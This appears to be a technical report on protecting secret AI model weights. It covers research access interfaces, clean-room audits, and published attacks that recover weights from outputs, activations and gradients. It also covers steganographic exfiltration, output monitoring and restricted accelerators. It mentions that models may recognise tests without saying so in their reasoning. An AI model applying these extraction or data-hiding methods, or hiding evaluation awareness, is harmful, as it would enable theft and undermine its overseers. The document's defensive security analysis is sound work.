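| Information | Training data, earlier snapshots, related models | Depends on the base model's developer |

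Bucknall and Trager found that researchers drop some projects because they lack access to models, particularly projects about behavior that only the most capable models show. Sampling from a model, preferably after some fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations of its abilities and safety. Interpretability research often required both seeing and changing the model's internals.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs", interfaces for outside researchers. The core features would be token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, versions that stay available, families of related models, and better information about each model. None of these features requires reading the weights, so hardware that hides the weights could support them all. The interviewees disagreed about how soon interpretability would yield reliable tests, and Bucknall and Trager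 warned that access to model internals could become essential if it did.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behavior, argued that outside evaluators already need such access. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may not mention it in their written reasoning. An evaluator who can only read outputs may then mistake good behavior during a test for good behavior in general. An evaluator with access to activations can look for signs of this recognition, or try to suppress it and see whether the behavior changes.

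A remote user can work with a model's activations without holding its weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a programming library, NNsight, and a service, NDIF, that hosts large models for researchers. Suppose a researcher suspects that a pattern in the activations of layer 20 makes a model refuse requests. They write a few lines of code that take the output of layer 20, subtract the pattern and let the model continue. NNsight turns these lines into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to the server as text instead of running the lines immediately. Every GPU that holds a slice of the model receives the whole graph, and the server collects the results for the researcher to retrieve.

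The whole request arrives before anything runs, so a server could check each operation against a list of permitted ones, much as GuardNN limits an accelerator's instructions. But NDIF is meant to save researchers from loading huge models whose weights are already public, and NNsight gives access to the inputs and outputs of every part of the model. A service for secret weights would have to be much stricter, because a layer's inputs and outputs together can reveal its weight matrix.

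In another approach, the auditor writes the program and both sides approve it in advance. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe one such system, a "verifiable clean room" built with software from their company, Tinfoil. The auditor supplies the test questions and code, and the developer supplies the weights. Both go into a trusted execution environment, whose attestation shows each side exactly what ran. The auditor receives only the agreed results, and the developer doesn't see the questions. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, designed a set of permitted operations for these audits, including recording and altering activations and tracing which component networks a mixture-of-experts model uses.

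Pour Demain tested the arrangement on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. With the tool for reading activations attached, protection made the model 33.4% slower, compared with 6.7% in normal use. Further timings show where the difference comes from:

| Setup | Unprotected | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded operations, no inspection | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
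| Separate operations, no inspection | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate operations, with inspection | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. Normally the software records the sequence once, and the host replays it with a single instruction per token. The inspection tool runs small pieces of code on the host between layers, and replaying the recording would skip them. The host therefore has to issue every operation separately and, when protection is on, encrypt each exchange with the GPU.

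The percentages understate how much an audit slows things down, because they compare protected inspection with unprotected inspection. Protected inspection took nearly five times as long as normal unprotected use (2.168 seconds against 0.445), and most of the extra time came from giving up the recordings. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could issue separate operations only for the layers under study. An audit is also short compared with training or serving a model, so a developer could probably tolerate the delay.

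Evaluators have also used trusted execution environments to test a model whose weights are secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small first trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports later tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by Singapore's AI safety institute and the auditing organization AVERI. The evaluators used unreleased prompts, and both sides put their confidential material into protected GPUs on Google's cloud. Unlike those tests, which relied on prompts, Pour Demain's work examined activations, but it used a model whose weights anyone can download.

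## What outputs and gradients reveal about hidden weights

A chip with no command for reading weights can still give them away in its ordinary results. Suppose a chip holds the matrix

```
W = |  2  -1 |
    |  3   4 |
```

and returns `y = Wx` for any input `x`. The input (1, 0) produces (2, 3), which is the first column of `W`, and the input (0, 1) produces the second column, (−1, 4). Now suppose the chip returns only the gradient of the input, `Wᵀd`, for an error `d` that the user chooses. The error (1, 0) then produces the first row, (2, −1), and the error (0, 1) produces the second row, (3, 4).

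A user can recover a matrix with 10,000 columns by collecting its outputs for any 10,000 inputs, as long as no input is a linear combination of the others, and solving a set of linear equations. A matrix with more columns takes more requests, but the method is the same.

Stacking linear layers hides the individual matrices. If the chip computes `W₂W₁x`, the user can learn only the product `W₂W₁`, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 6 doesn't tell you whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. But the product is enough to copy the chip's behavior. The weights of real networks are harder to work out because these networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, so the output isn't a fixed matrix times the input.

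### Small networks and the bends in their output

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a hidden unit computes `max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 6)` and the network multiplies the result by 2 before adding it to the output. While `3x₁ + x₂` is below 6, the unit contributes nothing. Once the input crosses that line, the slope of the output jumps by 6 in the direction of `x₁` and by 2 in the direction of `x₂`. An attacker who finds the crossing and measures the slope on both sides learns that the unit's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. The attacker doesn't need their scale, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

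Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these bends in 2020 to recover small networks of the size that researchers train to recognize handwritten digits, as Shi and Fu (2026) recount in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. `max(0, z)` and `max(0, −z)` bend equally sharply at the same place, so the bend doesn't reveal the unit's sign, meaning the side on which it is active. The 2020 attack took exponential time to find these signs. Later researchers found them in polynomial time and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters.

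Researchers have since adapted these attacks to other settings. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on deep ReLU networks that recovers the weights and the signs. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which have no sharp bends but are nearly straight outside a narrow curved region. Other attacks use only the network's final answer, such as "dog" or "car". Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute an earlier finding that this takes only polynomial time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They argue that the number of queries can grow exponentially with depth.

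### The final layer of commercial language models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on commercial models through their outputs. The last layer of a language model turns a list of `h` hidden values into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than `h`, so the scores are far from independent. In a toy model with three tokens, one hidden value and the final weights (1, 2, 3), every list of scores is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), such as (2, 4, 6) or (5, 10, 15). A user who collects a few lists can tell that the model has one hidden value and work out the weights up to a scale factor. For a real model, the attacker collects more than `h` lists and counts the independent ones, which gives `h`. The same calculation gives the final weight matrix up to an unknown `h × h` change of coordinates.

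Commercial services didn't return every score. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could therefore push any four tokens into the top five, compare them with the fifth, which served as a reference, and subtract the bias to learn four scores per query.

Carlini and colleagues' attack recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada model for about $4 and that of babbage for $12, showing that the models' hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 Turbo model cost about $200. They estimated that extracting its final layer would cost up to $2,000, but did not do so.

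After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The proposed defenses included forbidding users to combine a bias with log-probabilities, replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens, adding noise and limiting the number of queries. Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop the attack by itself, because an attacker can still work out the scores by adjusting the biases until the model outputs a different token. This takes about 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the log-probabilities are visible.

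A remote training service such as Tinker could be open to the same attack even if it offers no bias, because it returns log-probabilities for target tokens that the user chooses. For a model with 10,000 hidden values and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a user could send one text of about 10,000 tokens 200,000 times, using a single vocabulary token as the target at every position and changing that token each time. These 2 billion tokens would cost about $10,000 at RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand. If the service accepted only targets that match the text, the attacker would have to send about 2 billion short texts instead, which rate limits could stop.

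The final layer of this model has 2 billion weights, or 0.2% of a trillion. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

### Attacks on the blocks inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, which consist of many similar blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Since the start of 2026, researchers have learned to recover the weights of both under favorable conditions.

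*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can recover the weights of an attention layer with a single head by querying it. The head computes a weighted average over the tokens, and a hidden matrix gives each token a score that determines its share. The attacker first sends inputs of one token, which receives the entire share, so the output shows what each token contributes. With two tokens, the output then reveals how the head divided its attention. If one token receives a share of 0.73, its score is higher than the other's by 1, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Each such difference gives a linear equation in the entries of the hidden matrix. For tokens represented by `d` numbers, about `d²` queries are enough. In layers with several heads, different weights can produce the same outputs, so no attacker can identify the originals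 from queries alone, but any equivalent weights work just as well.

Shi and Fu attacked the feed-forward networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three model families with public weights. They chose the inputs to a single network, compared its outputs for `x` and `−x`, and measured how the outputs curved. For parts of six Qwen layers running at high precision, the recovered weights reproduced the outputs with a median error below one part in 100,000. At the precisions ordinary hardware uses, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of those attempts recovered every stored weight.

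In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026), two researchers connected with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used 8,193 queries to recover the weight directions of feed-forward networks in small image-recognition models. The recovered directions scored above 0.91 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Rounding the outputs or adding noise lowered the score substantially, but they restored it to about 0.91 by changing the spacing of their test inputs.

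These feed-forward experiments gave the attacker direct access to one part of a block. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026), the attacker instead chooses the vectors that enter a complete block and sees only the block's output for the last token. The attack estimates the combined effect of the attention heads and uses that estimate to recover the feed-forward network. It then separates the individual heads and adjusts all the recovered weights together to match the observed outputs.

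All 72 test runs succeeded. A block with 2,592 parameters took 13,486 queries, and one with about 1.05 million took 268,088. That is about 20 times as many queries for about 400 times as many parameters. The recovered blocks' outputs were off by at most 0.11% in one common 16-bit format and 0.82% in another.

These results make low precision a weaker defense than it seemed. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks. Zheng and colleagues needed neither 64-bit arithmetic nor a simple structure, but their blocks were small and had random rather than trained weights.

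In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why attacks on whole networks didn't work on commercial language models. Two of them still stand:

| Obstacle in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear functions other than ReLU | Asselineau and colleagues and Shi and Fu can handle several |
| Attention and other transformer components | Zheng and colleagues recover one complete block |
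| Outputs of limited precision | Zheng and colleagues succeed at 16 bits |
| Users send tokens, so they can't change an input by a tiny amount | These attacks still require freely chosen vectors |
| Size | The largest recovered block has about a million parameters |

Deeper models are also harder to extract. Zheng and colleagues report that another group extracted small transformers with several layers in November 2026, but the attack relied on extremely precise arithmetic and access to the final values for every token. Shi and Fu describe inferring the responses of a model's inner blocks from its final outputs as an unsolved problem. No published attack comes close to recovering a full commercial model through its normal interface.

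### Activations and gradients

A contributor to the AI safety forum mentioned earlier suspected that interpretability research would make it impossible to hide weights. The contributor argued that researchers need to see activations, and that someone who probes them systematically can solve for the weights.

The argument is correct for an interface that returns raw activations from both sides of a weight matrix. Every token that passes through the model supplies one input to the matrix and one output. If the matrix has 10,000 columns, a text of 10,000 tokens can supply enough equations to solve for it, and the same text supplies equations for the other layers too. Some complications make this harder but would not stop a patient attacker. More tokens are needed if the model uses ReLU, which turns some outputs into zeros that give no equation, or if it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which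 each component network processes only some of the tokens. Rounding also makes the solution approximate.

An interface that lets researchers alter activations is even more dangerous, because they could feed any vector into a block. The attacks on transformer blocks require this ability, which ordinary users lack because they can only enter tokens.

This method's weakness is the amount of data it needs. To solve for a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, the attacker has to read 100 million input values and 100 million output values, twice as many numbers as the matrix contains. An interface could instead return one number per token, such as how strongly the activations match a pattern the researcher suspects is present. Collecting even 100 million numbers would then take 100 million tokens. The clean room that Pour Demain tested is stricter, since it releases only agreed results. So the forum argument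 rules out unrestricted access to activations, but not all interpretability research.

Gradients are just as revealing. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is `δ h_inᵀ`. Every row is a multiple of `h_in` and every column is a multiple of `δ`, so anyone who sees the gradient learns both vectors, up to a scale factor. The gradients of two neighboring layers therefore reveal `δ` for each layer. The backward pass computes the earlier layer's `δ` from the later layer's by multiplying by `Wᵀ` and by the slope of `f`, so each token again provides equations for `W`. Training normally adds up the gradients of many tokens, which would mix the equations together, but a user who controls the batch can limit it to a single token.

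Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration that gradients alone were enough to copy a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit. A service that trains models with secret weights therefore shouldn't return gradients.

### How much output an exact copy requires

Whatever method an attacker uses, the outputs must carry enough information to specify the weights. One trillion 16-bit weights hold up to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, so an exact copy requires at least

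`1.6 × 10¹³ / 17.6 ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens`

If the service returns a 16-bit score for every token in the vocabulary, each query reveals up to 3.2 million bits, and the minimum falls to 5 million queries. The minimum is higher for an ordinary language model, because all the scores depend on a much smaller set of hidden values. With 10,000 hidden values of 16 bits each, a query reveals at most 160,000 bits about the layers before the last one, so the minimum is about 100 million queries.

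The calculation assumes that the attacker wants every bit, knows nothing about the weights beforehand and has no other source of information, such as response times. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. An attacker who knows enough to repeat the training needs no outputs. An attacker may also accept a less precise copy. According to Carlini and colleagues, providers typically store large production models with 4 or 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the minimum falls to about 2.3 × 10¹¹ tokens.

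To steal a fine-tuned version of a public model, a thief needs only the changes to the weights. Tinker's largest example checkpoint is 306 megabytes and could fit into 140 million tokens. The bound doesn't apply to distillation, which only imitates the old model's answers.

An outside user who has to infer the weights will need far more output than the minimum. In Zheng and colleagues' largest test, the attacker received about 65 numbers for every parameter recovered.

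An intruder who controls the server has a much easier task, because they can read the weights and encode them directly in the outgoing tokens. This takes close to the minimum number of tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, 9 × 10¹¹ tokens would cost about $4.5 million to generate. A service with 100 million users would send that many once each user had received 9,000 tokens, so the size of the weights alone doesn't protect a popular model from a compromised server.

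### Limiting and checking what leaves

The draft SL5 standard limits outgoing data physically. Thiergart and colleagues place every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, in an isolated "Weight Enclave". Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it, so the cap holds even if intruders control the software inside and nobody notices them. The draft doesn't set a number, and leaves each organization to choose a limit that suits its models and the attackers it expects. Two possible limits show how much the choice matters for a trillion-parameter model:

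| | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the copy | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Time to send it at 1 MB per second | 23 days | 6 days |
| Time to send it at 10 kB per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

The lower limit would be a serious obstacle, but RAND's definition of SL5 allows the attacker several years, so a theft that takes 1.6 years is still feasible. These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would leave no room for legitimate output and would be easy to notice. A thief who kept to 1% of the traffic to avoid being noticed would need 100 times as long.

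The lower limit would also restrict legitimate work. At 17.6 bits per token, 10 kB per second allows about 4,500 tokens per second, enough for 100 users to receive 45 each. That might suit an internal research facility, but not a public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it.

They suggest several ways to save capacity. The enclave can send only a model's answer, without its written reasoning, or combine many results into one. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted physical media.

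Thiergart and colleagues also call for regular exfiltration tests and monitoring for steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking content. Weights written out directly as tokens would look like gibberish, so a contributor to the forum proposed treating all outgoing data as text and blocking anything to which a language model assigns too low a probability. This would catch a crude attempt, but an intruder could hide the data in the choice between equally natural words.

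A stricter check is to recompute some of the answers on a separate, trusted machine. That machine runs the same model on the same input with the same random numbers, then compares its tokens with those the server sent. If the two machines always agreed exactly, an honest server could give only one answer to each request, and an intruder could not change a token without risking detection.

Small rounding differences between machines can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches. Suppose this lets an intruder choose freely between two tokens at one position in every hundred. They could then send one bit per hundred tokens, so a 16-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Generating them would cost about $8 billion at half a cent per thousand, compared with $4.5 million without the check.

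Checking answers by recomputing them does not stop an outside user from working out the weights from genuine answers, because those answers pass the check. To defend against this, a service has to limit how many numbers it returns and how precise they are.

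## Why large-scale training does not fit a fixed set of operations

GuardNN needs only a short list of instructions to train a model on one simulated accelerator. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of accelerators at once, and they keep changing their methods, sometimes in the middle of a run. "Fully restricted compute" would be hardware that can perform only a fixed list of operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that security features in hardware take years to develop, so designers would have to write that list long before anyone used it.

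### New architectures and custom kernels

Every training step still consists mostly of matrix multiplications, but the operations around them change from model to model. In a standard attention layer, the model compares each token with every earlier one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in which most layers reduce this work in one of two ways. Some compress every 4 tokens into one entry and then use only the 1,024 entries that score highest for the current token. The others compress every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. A chip with a built-in instruction for standard attention could not run either kind of layer.

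DeepSeek also changed the update rule. Adam adjusts each weight using only that weight's own gradients. For most of its weights, DeepSeek used Muon, which takes a whole matrix `M` of accumulated gradients and replaces it ten times in a row with

`aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M`

where `a`, `b` and `c` are preset numbers. This evens out the matrix so that a few directions don't dominate the update. A built-in Adam instruction could not do this calculation.

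Muon in turn needed corrections, because attention scores can grow out of control when it is used. Some developers therefore scale down the weights responsible. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes new code for this in three software libraries. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that a similar rule shrank one set of weights toward zero in early experiments and had to be rewritten.

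A chip could handle such changes if it offered general arithmetic instead of finished algorithms. Muon's formula requires only multiplication, addition and swapping a matrix's rows and columns. But running each operation separately is slower. DeepSeek's design would have required hundreds of small operations, many of which would write their results to memory for the next one to read. Its engineers replaced most of them with fused kernels, which perform several operations together and keep the intermediate results on the chip. One of these kernels, which exchanges data with other chips while it computes, ran inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions. An accelerator like GuardNN might slow down even more without fusion, because it has to encrypt everything it writes to outside memory.

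### Failures and checkpoints

Large clusters fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on up to 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 100,000-GPU cluster at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) cites another estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at the same scale. On a cluster of 504 GPUs, Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days.

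Meta's GPUs save their weights and optimizer state to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every half hour. If the weights could never leave a chip, its first serious failure would destroy part of the model. Letting them leave in encrypted form solves this. Meta trains 10 to 20 copies of the model in parallel, and only one copy has to save its state. If that copy occupies 5,000 accelerators and its state is 16 TB, each accelerator has to encrypt only 3.2 GB.

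Managing the keys is harder. A replacement chip has to decrypt checkpoints that a failed chip wrote, so the key can't belong to a single chip. Somebody has to keep a list of approved chips, and anyone who can add a counterfeit chip to that list can read the model. A chip removed from the cluster for repair may also still contain the key, and faulty GPU memory caused more interruptions than anything else in Meta's 32,000-GPU training job. Old checkpoints are another problem, because if a chip limits how many answers it gives and stores the count with the model, reloading an earlier checkpoint resets the count.

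Developers have also made recovery faster in ways that expose the weights to the host. When a machine breaks in the system that Salpekar and colleagues built, only the copy of the model that uses that machine stops, and it catches up by fetching the current state from a healthy copy. The system raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. But the healthy GPU writes its state into the host's memory, and the recovering GPU downloads it from there.

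*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) stores small records of recent changes in the memory of the same machine and its neighbors, and sends full copies to remote storage. Saving a checkpoint took less than 10 seconds for models of up to 40 billion parameters. Both methods could work with encrypted data, because the host only stores it and passes it on. The small records would need encryption too.

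### Moving weights between chips

GuardNN covers a single accelerator, but accelerators in a frontier cluster exchange weights and gradients throughout every training step. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that verify each other's identity without relying on the host and encrypt everything they exchange. The host could still direct the traffic, because choosing where data goes doesn't require reading it. At Meta, ordinary processors already determine which machines take part in an exchange and how to handle errors, while the GPUs move the data and do the arithmetic.

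Reinforcement learning adds another kind of transfer, because one group of chips generates answers, another group trains on them, and the first group needs the new weights after each update. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes sending a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in 1.3 seconds. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes direct GPU-to-GPU transfers.

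*WeightBridge* (2026) explains that training and serving software store the same weights in different orders and shapes, and divide them differently among the chips. This makes these transfers harder to encrypt than if the serving chips needed an exact copy. In the system described in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends 260 gigabytes after every step. The network could deliver that to a machine in about 0.7 seconds, but an update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software also has to gather, convert and reload the weights.

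Some component must rearrange the unencrypted weights, but it need not be the host. The controller in *fabric-lib* plans every transfer in advance using only the weights' names, shapes and number formats, and how they are split across chips. A restricted accelerator could follow such a plan without revealing any weight values to the host.

However, mistakes would be harder to find. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) reports transfers that appeared to succeed because every array had the right shape and format, even though the serving chips were no longer running the same model as the trainer. Checking shapes and formats does not catch such errors, so the chips in a restricted accelerator would have to compare the actual weights and report only whether they matched.

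### Quantization and merging

Some routine operations take weights as input and produce weights as output. One is quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory and time. For example, the weights 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1 can become the small integers 7, −3 and 1 with a shared scale of 0.1. The software in *FP8-RL* (2026) converts the model from 16 to 8 bits at every reinforcement learning step. The quantized model is a smaller copy that works almost as well, so a chip must keep it as secret as the original. If the chip does, quantization is safe to put on the list.

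Merging, which averages the weights of two models, is riskier. If a user can merge a secret model with one of their own and choose the proportions for each layer, they could keep one secret block and replace all the other layers with ones that pass values through unchanged. If they also choose the numbers that represent each token, they control what enters the secret block and can see what leaves it. Zheng and colleagues needed this access to extract a transformer block.

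A chip could prevent this by merging only models it already keeps secret, using the same mixing ratio for every weight. Developers can also combine models without merging them. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and then trained a single model to imitate them. This requires another round of training but no operation that mixes weights.

### Debugging and interpretability

While training DeepSeek-V4, the engineers saw sudden jumps in the error, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the next jump. They traced the problem to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. The model's way of choosing a component network for each token seemed to make these values worse. They found two remedies. The first makes that choice using the weights from several steps earlier. It slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only for a while after a jump. The second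 keeps certain activations within fixed limits, such as −10 to 10. DeepSeek acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand why they work.

A chip that enforced one fixed training sequence could not run the first remedy, but GuardNN probably could, because its host may send instructions in any order.

Faulty hardware can cause similar trouble. Salpekar and colleagues traced one error to 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. They then worked out which server held those parameters and tested it. This was one of 37 interruptions from numerical faults, all caused by seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days.

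A restricted chip could help find such a fault by reporting the largest value in each weight matrix. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 70,000 matrices in its component networks, so a 16-bit maximum for each would take 140 kilobytes per step. Over the roughly 350,000 steps of the run, that is 49 gigabytes, compared with 3.2 terabytes for the weights. But the chip has to fix which weights each maximum covers, because a user who could request the maximum of any range could request a range of one weight and read its value.

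Meta also looks for unreliable machines by repeating the same training run and comparing the checkpoints. A restricted chip could return a hash of each checkpoint instead of the checkpoint itself, because identical checkpoints have identical hashes. The comparison works only if every operation gives exactly the same result each time. Meta turns off some fast routines for this test, but DeepSeek has written repeatable kernels with little loss of speed.

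These measurements wouldn't help with a fault that nobody had thought to measure. Engineers would have to write a new diagnostic program, get it approved and wait for the fault to happen again. Interpretability researchers would face that delay constantly, because much of their work is inventing new measurements. A fixed set of approved tests, like the one in Pour Demain's clean room, is better suited to audits than to exploratory research.

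### Testing the chips

Manufacturers need to read a chip's internal state to test it, so they commonly connect its registers into long chains. Test equipment can then use a port to load a pattern, run the chip briefly and read out what every register contains. Anyone who used that port during training could read weights. The manufacturer can disable the port permanently after testing, or design the chip to erase its keys and memory before it enters test mode.

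But some defects appear only after the chip leaves the factory. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy training workloads can bring out faults that factory tests miss, and the chip may then produce wrong numbers without warning. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. If a chip has to erase its memory before anyone can examine it, a fault that occurs only with particular data may disappear. The chip could test itself and report only whether it passed, but such tests cover only the faults its designers expected.

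### How harmless operations combine into a leak

A programmable chip is hard to keep secret because a program that can read weights and write to an output can copy one to the other:

```
value = read(weights, i)
write(output, value)
```

Training can't do without the first line, and allowing only approved operations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a chip offers three operations common in training: multiplying two arrays entry by entry, adding up the entries of an array, and reporting a single number as the loss. The host first multiplies a secret matrix by one of its own:

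```
|  2  -1 |     | 0  0 |     | 0  0 |
|  3   4 |  ×  | 1  0 |  =  | 3  0 |
```

It then adds up the entries and reports the result, 3, as the loss. That number is one of the weights, and the host can get the others by moving the 1. Thiergart and colleagues call such sequences composition attacks and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent them.

GuardNN avoids the problem only if the owner of the weights is the only one allowed to read the results. If anyone else is allowed to read them, a checker has to distinguish acceptable results from leaks. No algorithm can do this correctly for all programs, because there is a general limit on what software can determine about other software. A checker can therefore work only if it accepts only programs that are simple enough to analyze.

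### What the SL5 draft proposes

Thiergart and colleagues' first answer is to isolate the Weight Enclaves, which contain only software that the developer has tested and signed. The enclaves' accelerators must refuse to run unsigned kernels. Inside the enclaves, the draft also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once. Elsewhere on the protected network, people and AI systems may run unreviewed experiments in confined environments. A team could develop a new kernel there on a less sensitive model, then have the kernel tested and signed for the main run.

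Small tests miss some problems, though. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. Meta's engineers partly avoided this limitation by simulating a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors, often skipping the arithmetic and passing only the shapes of the data. They found many bugs before the GPUs arrived, including a 9-second delay that they cut to 0.7 seconds. The method needs no real weights, but it can't find bugs in the GPU code.

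Each enclave must also stay within one facility. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible because large transfers must go by physical media. They speculate that some training might still work, such as reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients on physical media once a day.

Signing shows who approved a kernel, but it doesn't stop a compromised host from running approved kernels in a harmful order. The draft suggests two ways to prevent that.

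One approach has the accelerator's firmware (its built-in control software) check that operations follow an approved sequence, as in one 2024 research design. For training, the sequence would be long. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that one training step of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips ran 206,503 kernels (small programs that run on the chip) in about 40 seconds. That length is manageable, because storing a 32-byte hash for each kernel would take only 6.6 megabytes.

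The bigger problem is that the sequence of operations changes during training. DeepSeek lengthened its training texts in stages from about 4,000 tokens to 1 million, changed the type of attention partway through, and had an emergency procedure for jumps in the error. Meta's system changes which machines take part whenever one fails. Reviewers would have to approve every variation in advance and make sure a host couldn't leak weights by switching between them.

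The second approach is to use a small number of fused kernels and verify that none leaks weights, alone or in combination. Fewer kernels give an attacker fewer pieces to combine. Most layers of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) need only 15 kernels to process a prompt and 11 to generate each token when the model serves users. This approach doesn't depend on the chip's manufacturer, but it may make the developer's software more complex.

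Some of the checking could be automatic. The compiler that DeepSeek uses for its kernels includes a theorem prover, which can check in seconds whether a kernel's memory accesses stay within bounds. DeepSeek uses it mainly to make kernels faster. Similar proofs could show that a kernel writes only to its assigned part of memory, but not that the results are safe to release.

The draft leaves open whether either approach is feasible for training, fine-tuning, interpretability or even inference, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. In a talk a year earlier (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart listed a radically simpler training system as an unsolved problem and hoped for one within one to two years.

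### Which constraints could go away

| Constraint | Why it exists | What would remain after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Free programs can copy weights to readable outputs | Principle | Limits on both programs and outputs |
| Raw activations reveal weights | Principle | Interpretability through summaries and approved tests |
| Engineers inspect weights to find faults | Present practice | Delays when a fault needs a new measurement |
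| Recovery and format conversion expose weights to the host | Present practice | Trust in whoever approves chips |
| Quantized and merged models are new copies of the weights | Present practice | Limits on which models users may merge |
| New architectures need new operations | Present practice | Slower general operations, or approval of each new kernel |
| Accelerators lack encrypted links and sequence checks | Time and money | Extra hardware and some loss of speed |
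| Test ports can read registers | Time and money | Harder diagnosis of faulty chips |

Serving a finished model fits a fixed set of operations best. The weights don't change, there are no gradients or optimizer state, and a few kernels do most of the computation. Each new architecture may need a new set of kernels, but a developer has time to verify them before release. So these constraints don't rule out fully restricted compute for serving, although a user could still learn something about the weights from the model's answers.

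Fine-tuning is harder, but the constraints don't rule it out. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes Tinker's few commands as flexible enough for many training algorithms. The architecture is already settled. With LoRA, the original weights also stay fixed, so only the small add-on has to move between training and serving chips after each update. The main difficulty is choosing which losses and other measurements the user may see.

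It would be impractical to limit frontier pretraining to a list of finished algorithms fixed when the chip is designed. General arithmetic operations, with encrypted checkpoints and links, could in principle do all the necessary calculations. However, training would be slower, and the developer would be least able to investigate unexpected faults in the runs where those faults are most expensive. A more realistic goal for pretraining is a programmable accelerator that runs only approved kernels. Developers could add new operations without replacing the chip, but this would require trust in the people and tools that approve the kernels.

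## Programmable accelerators that shut out the host computer

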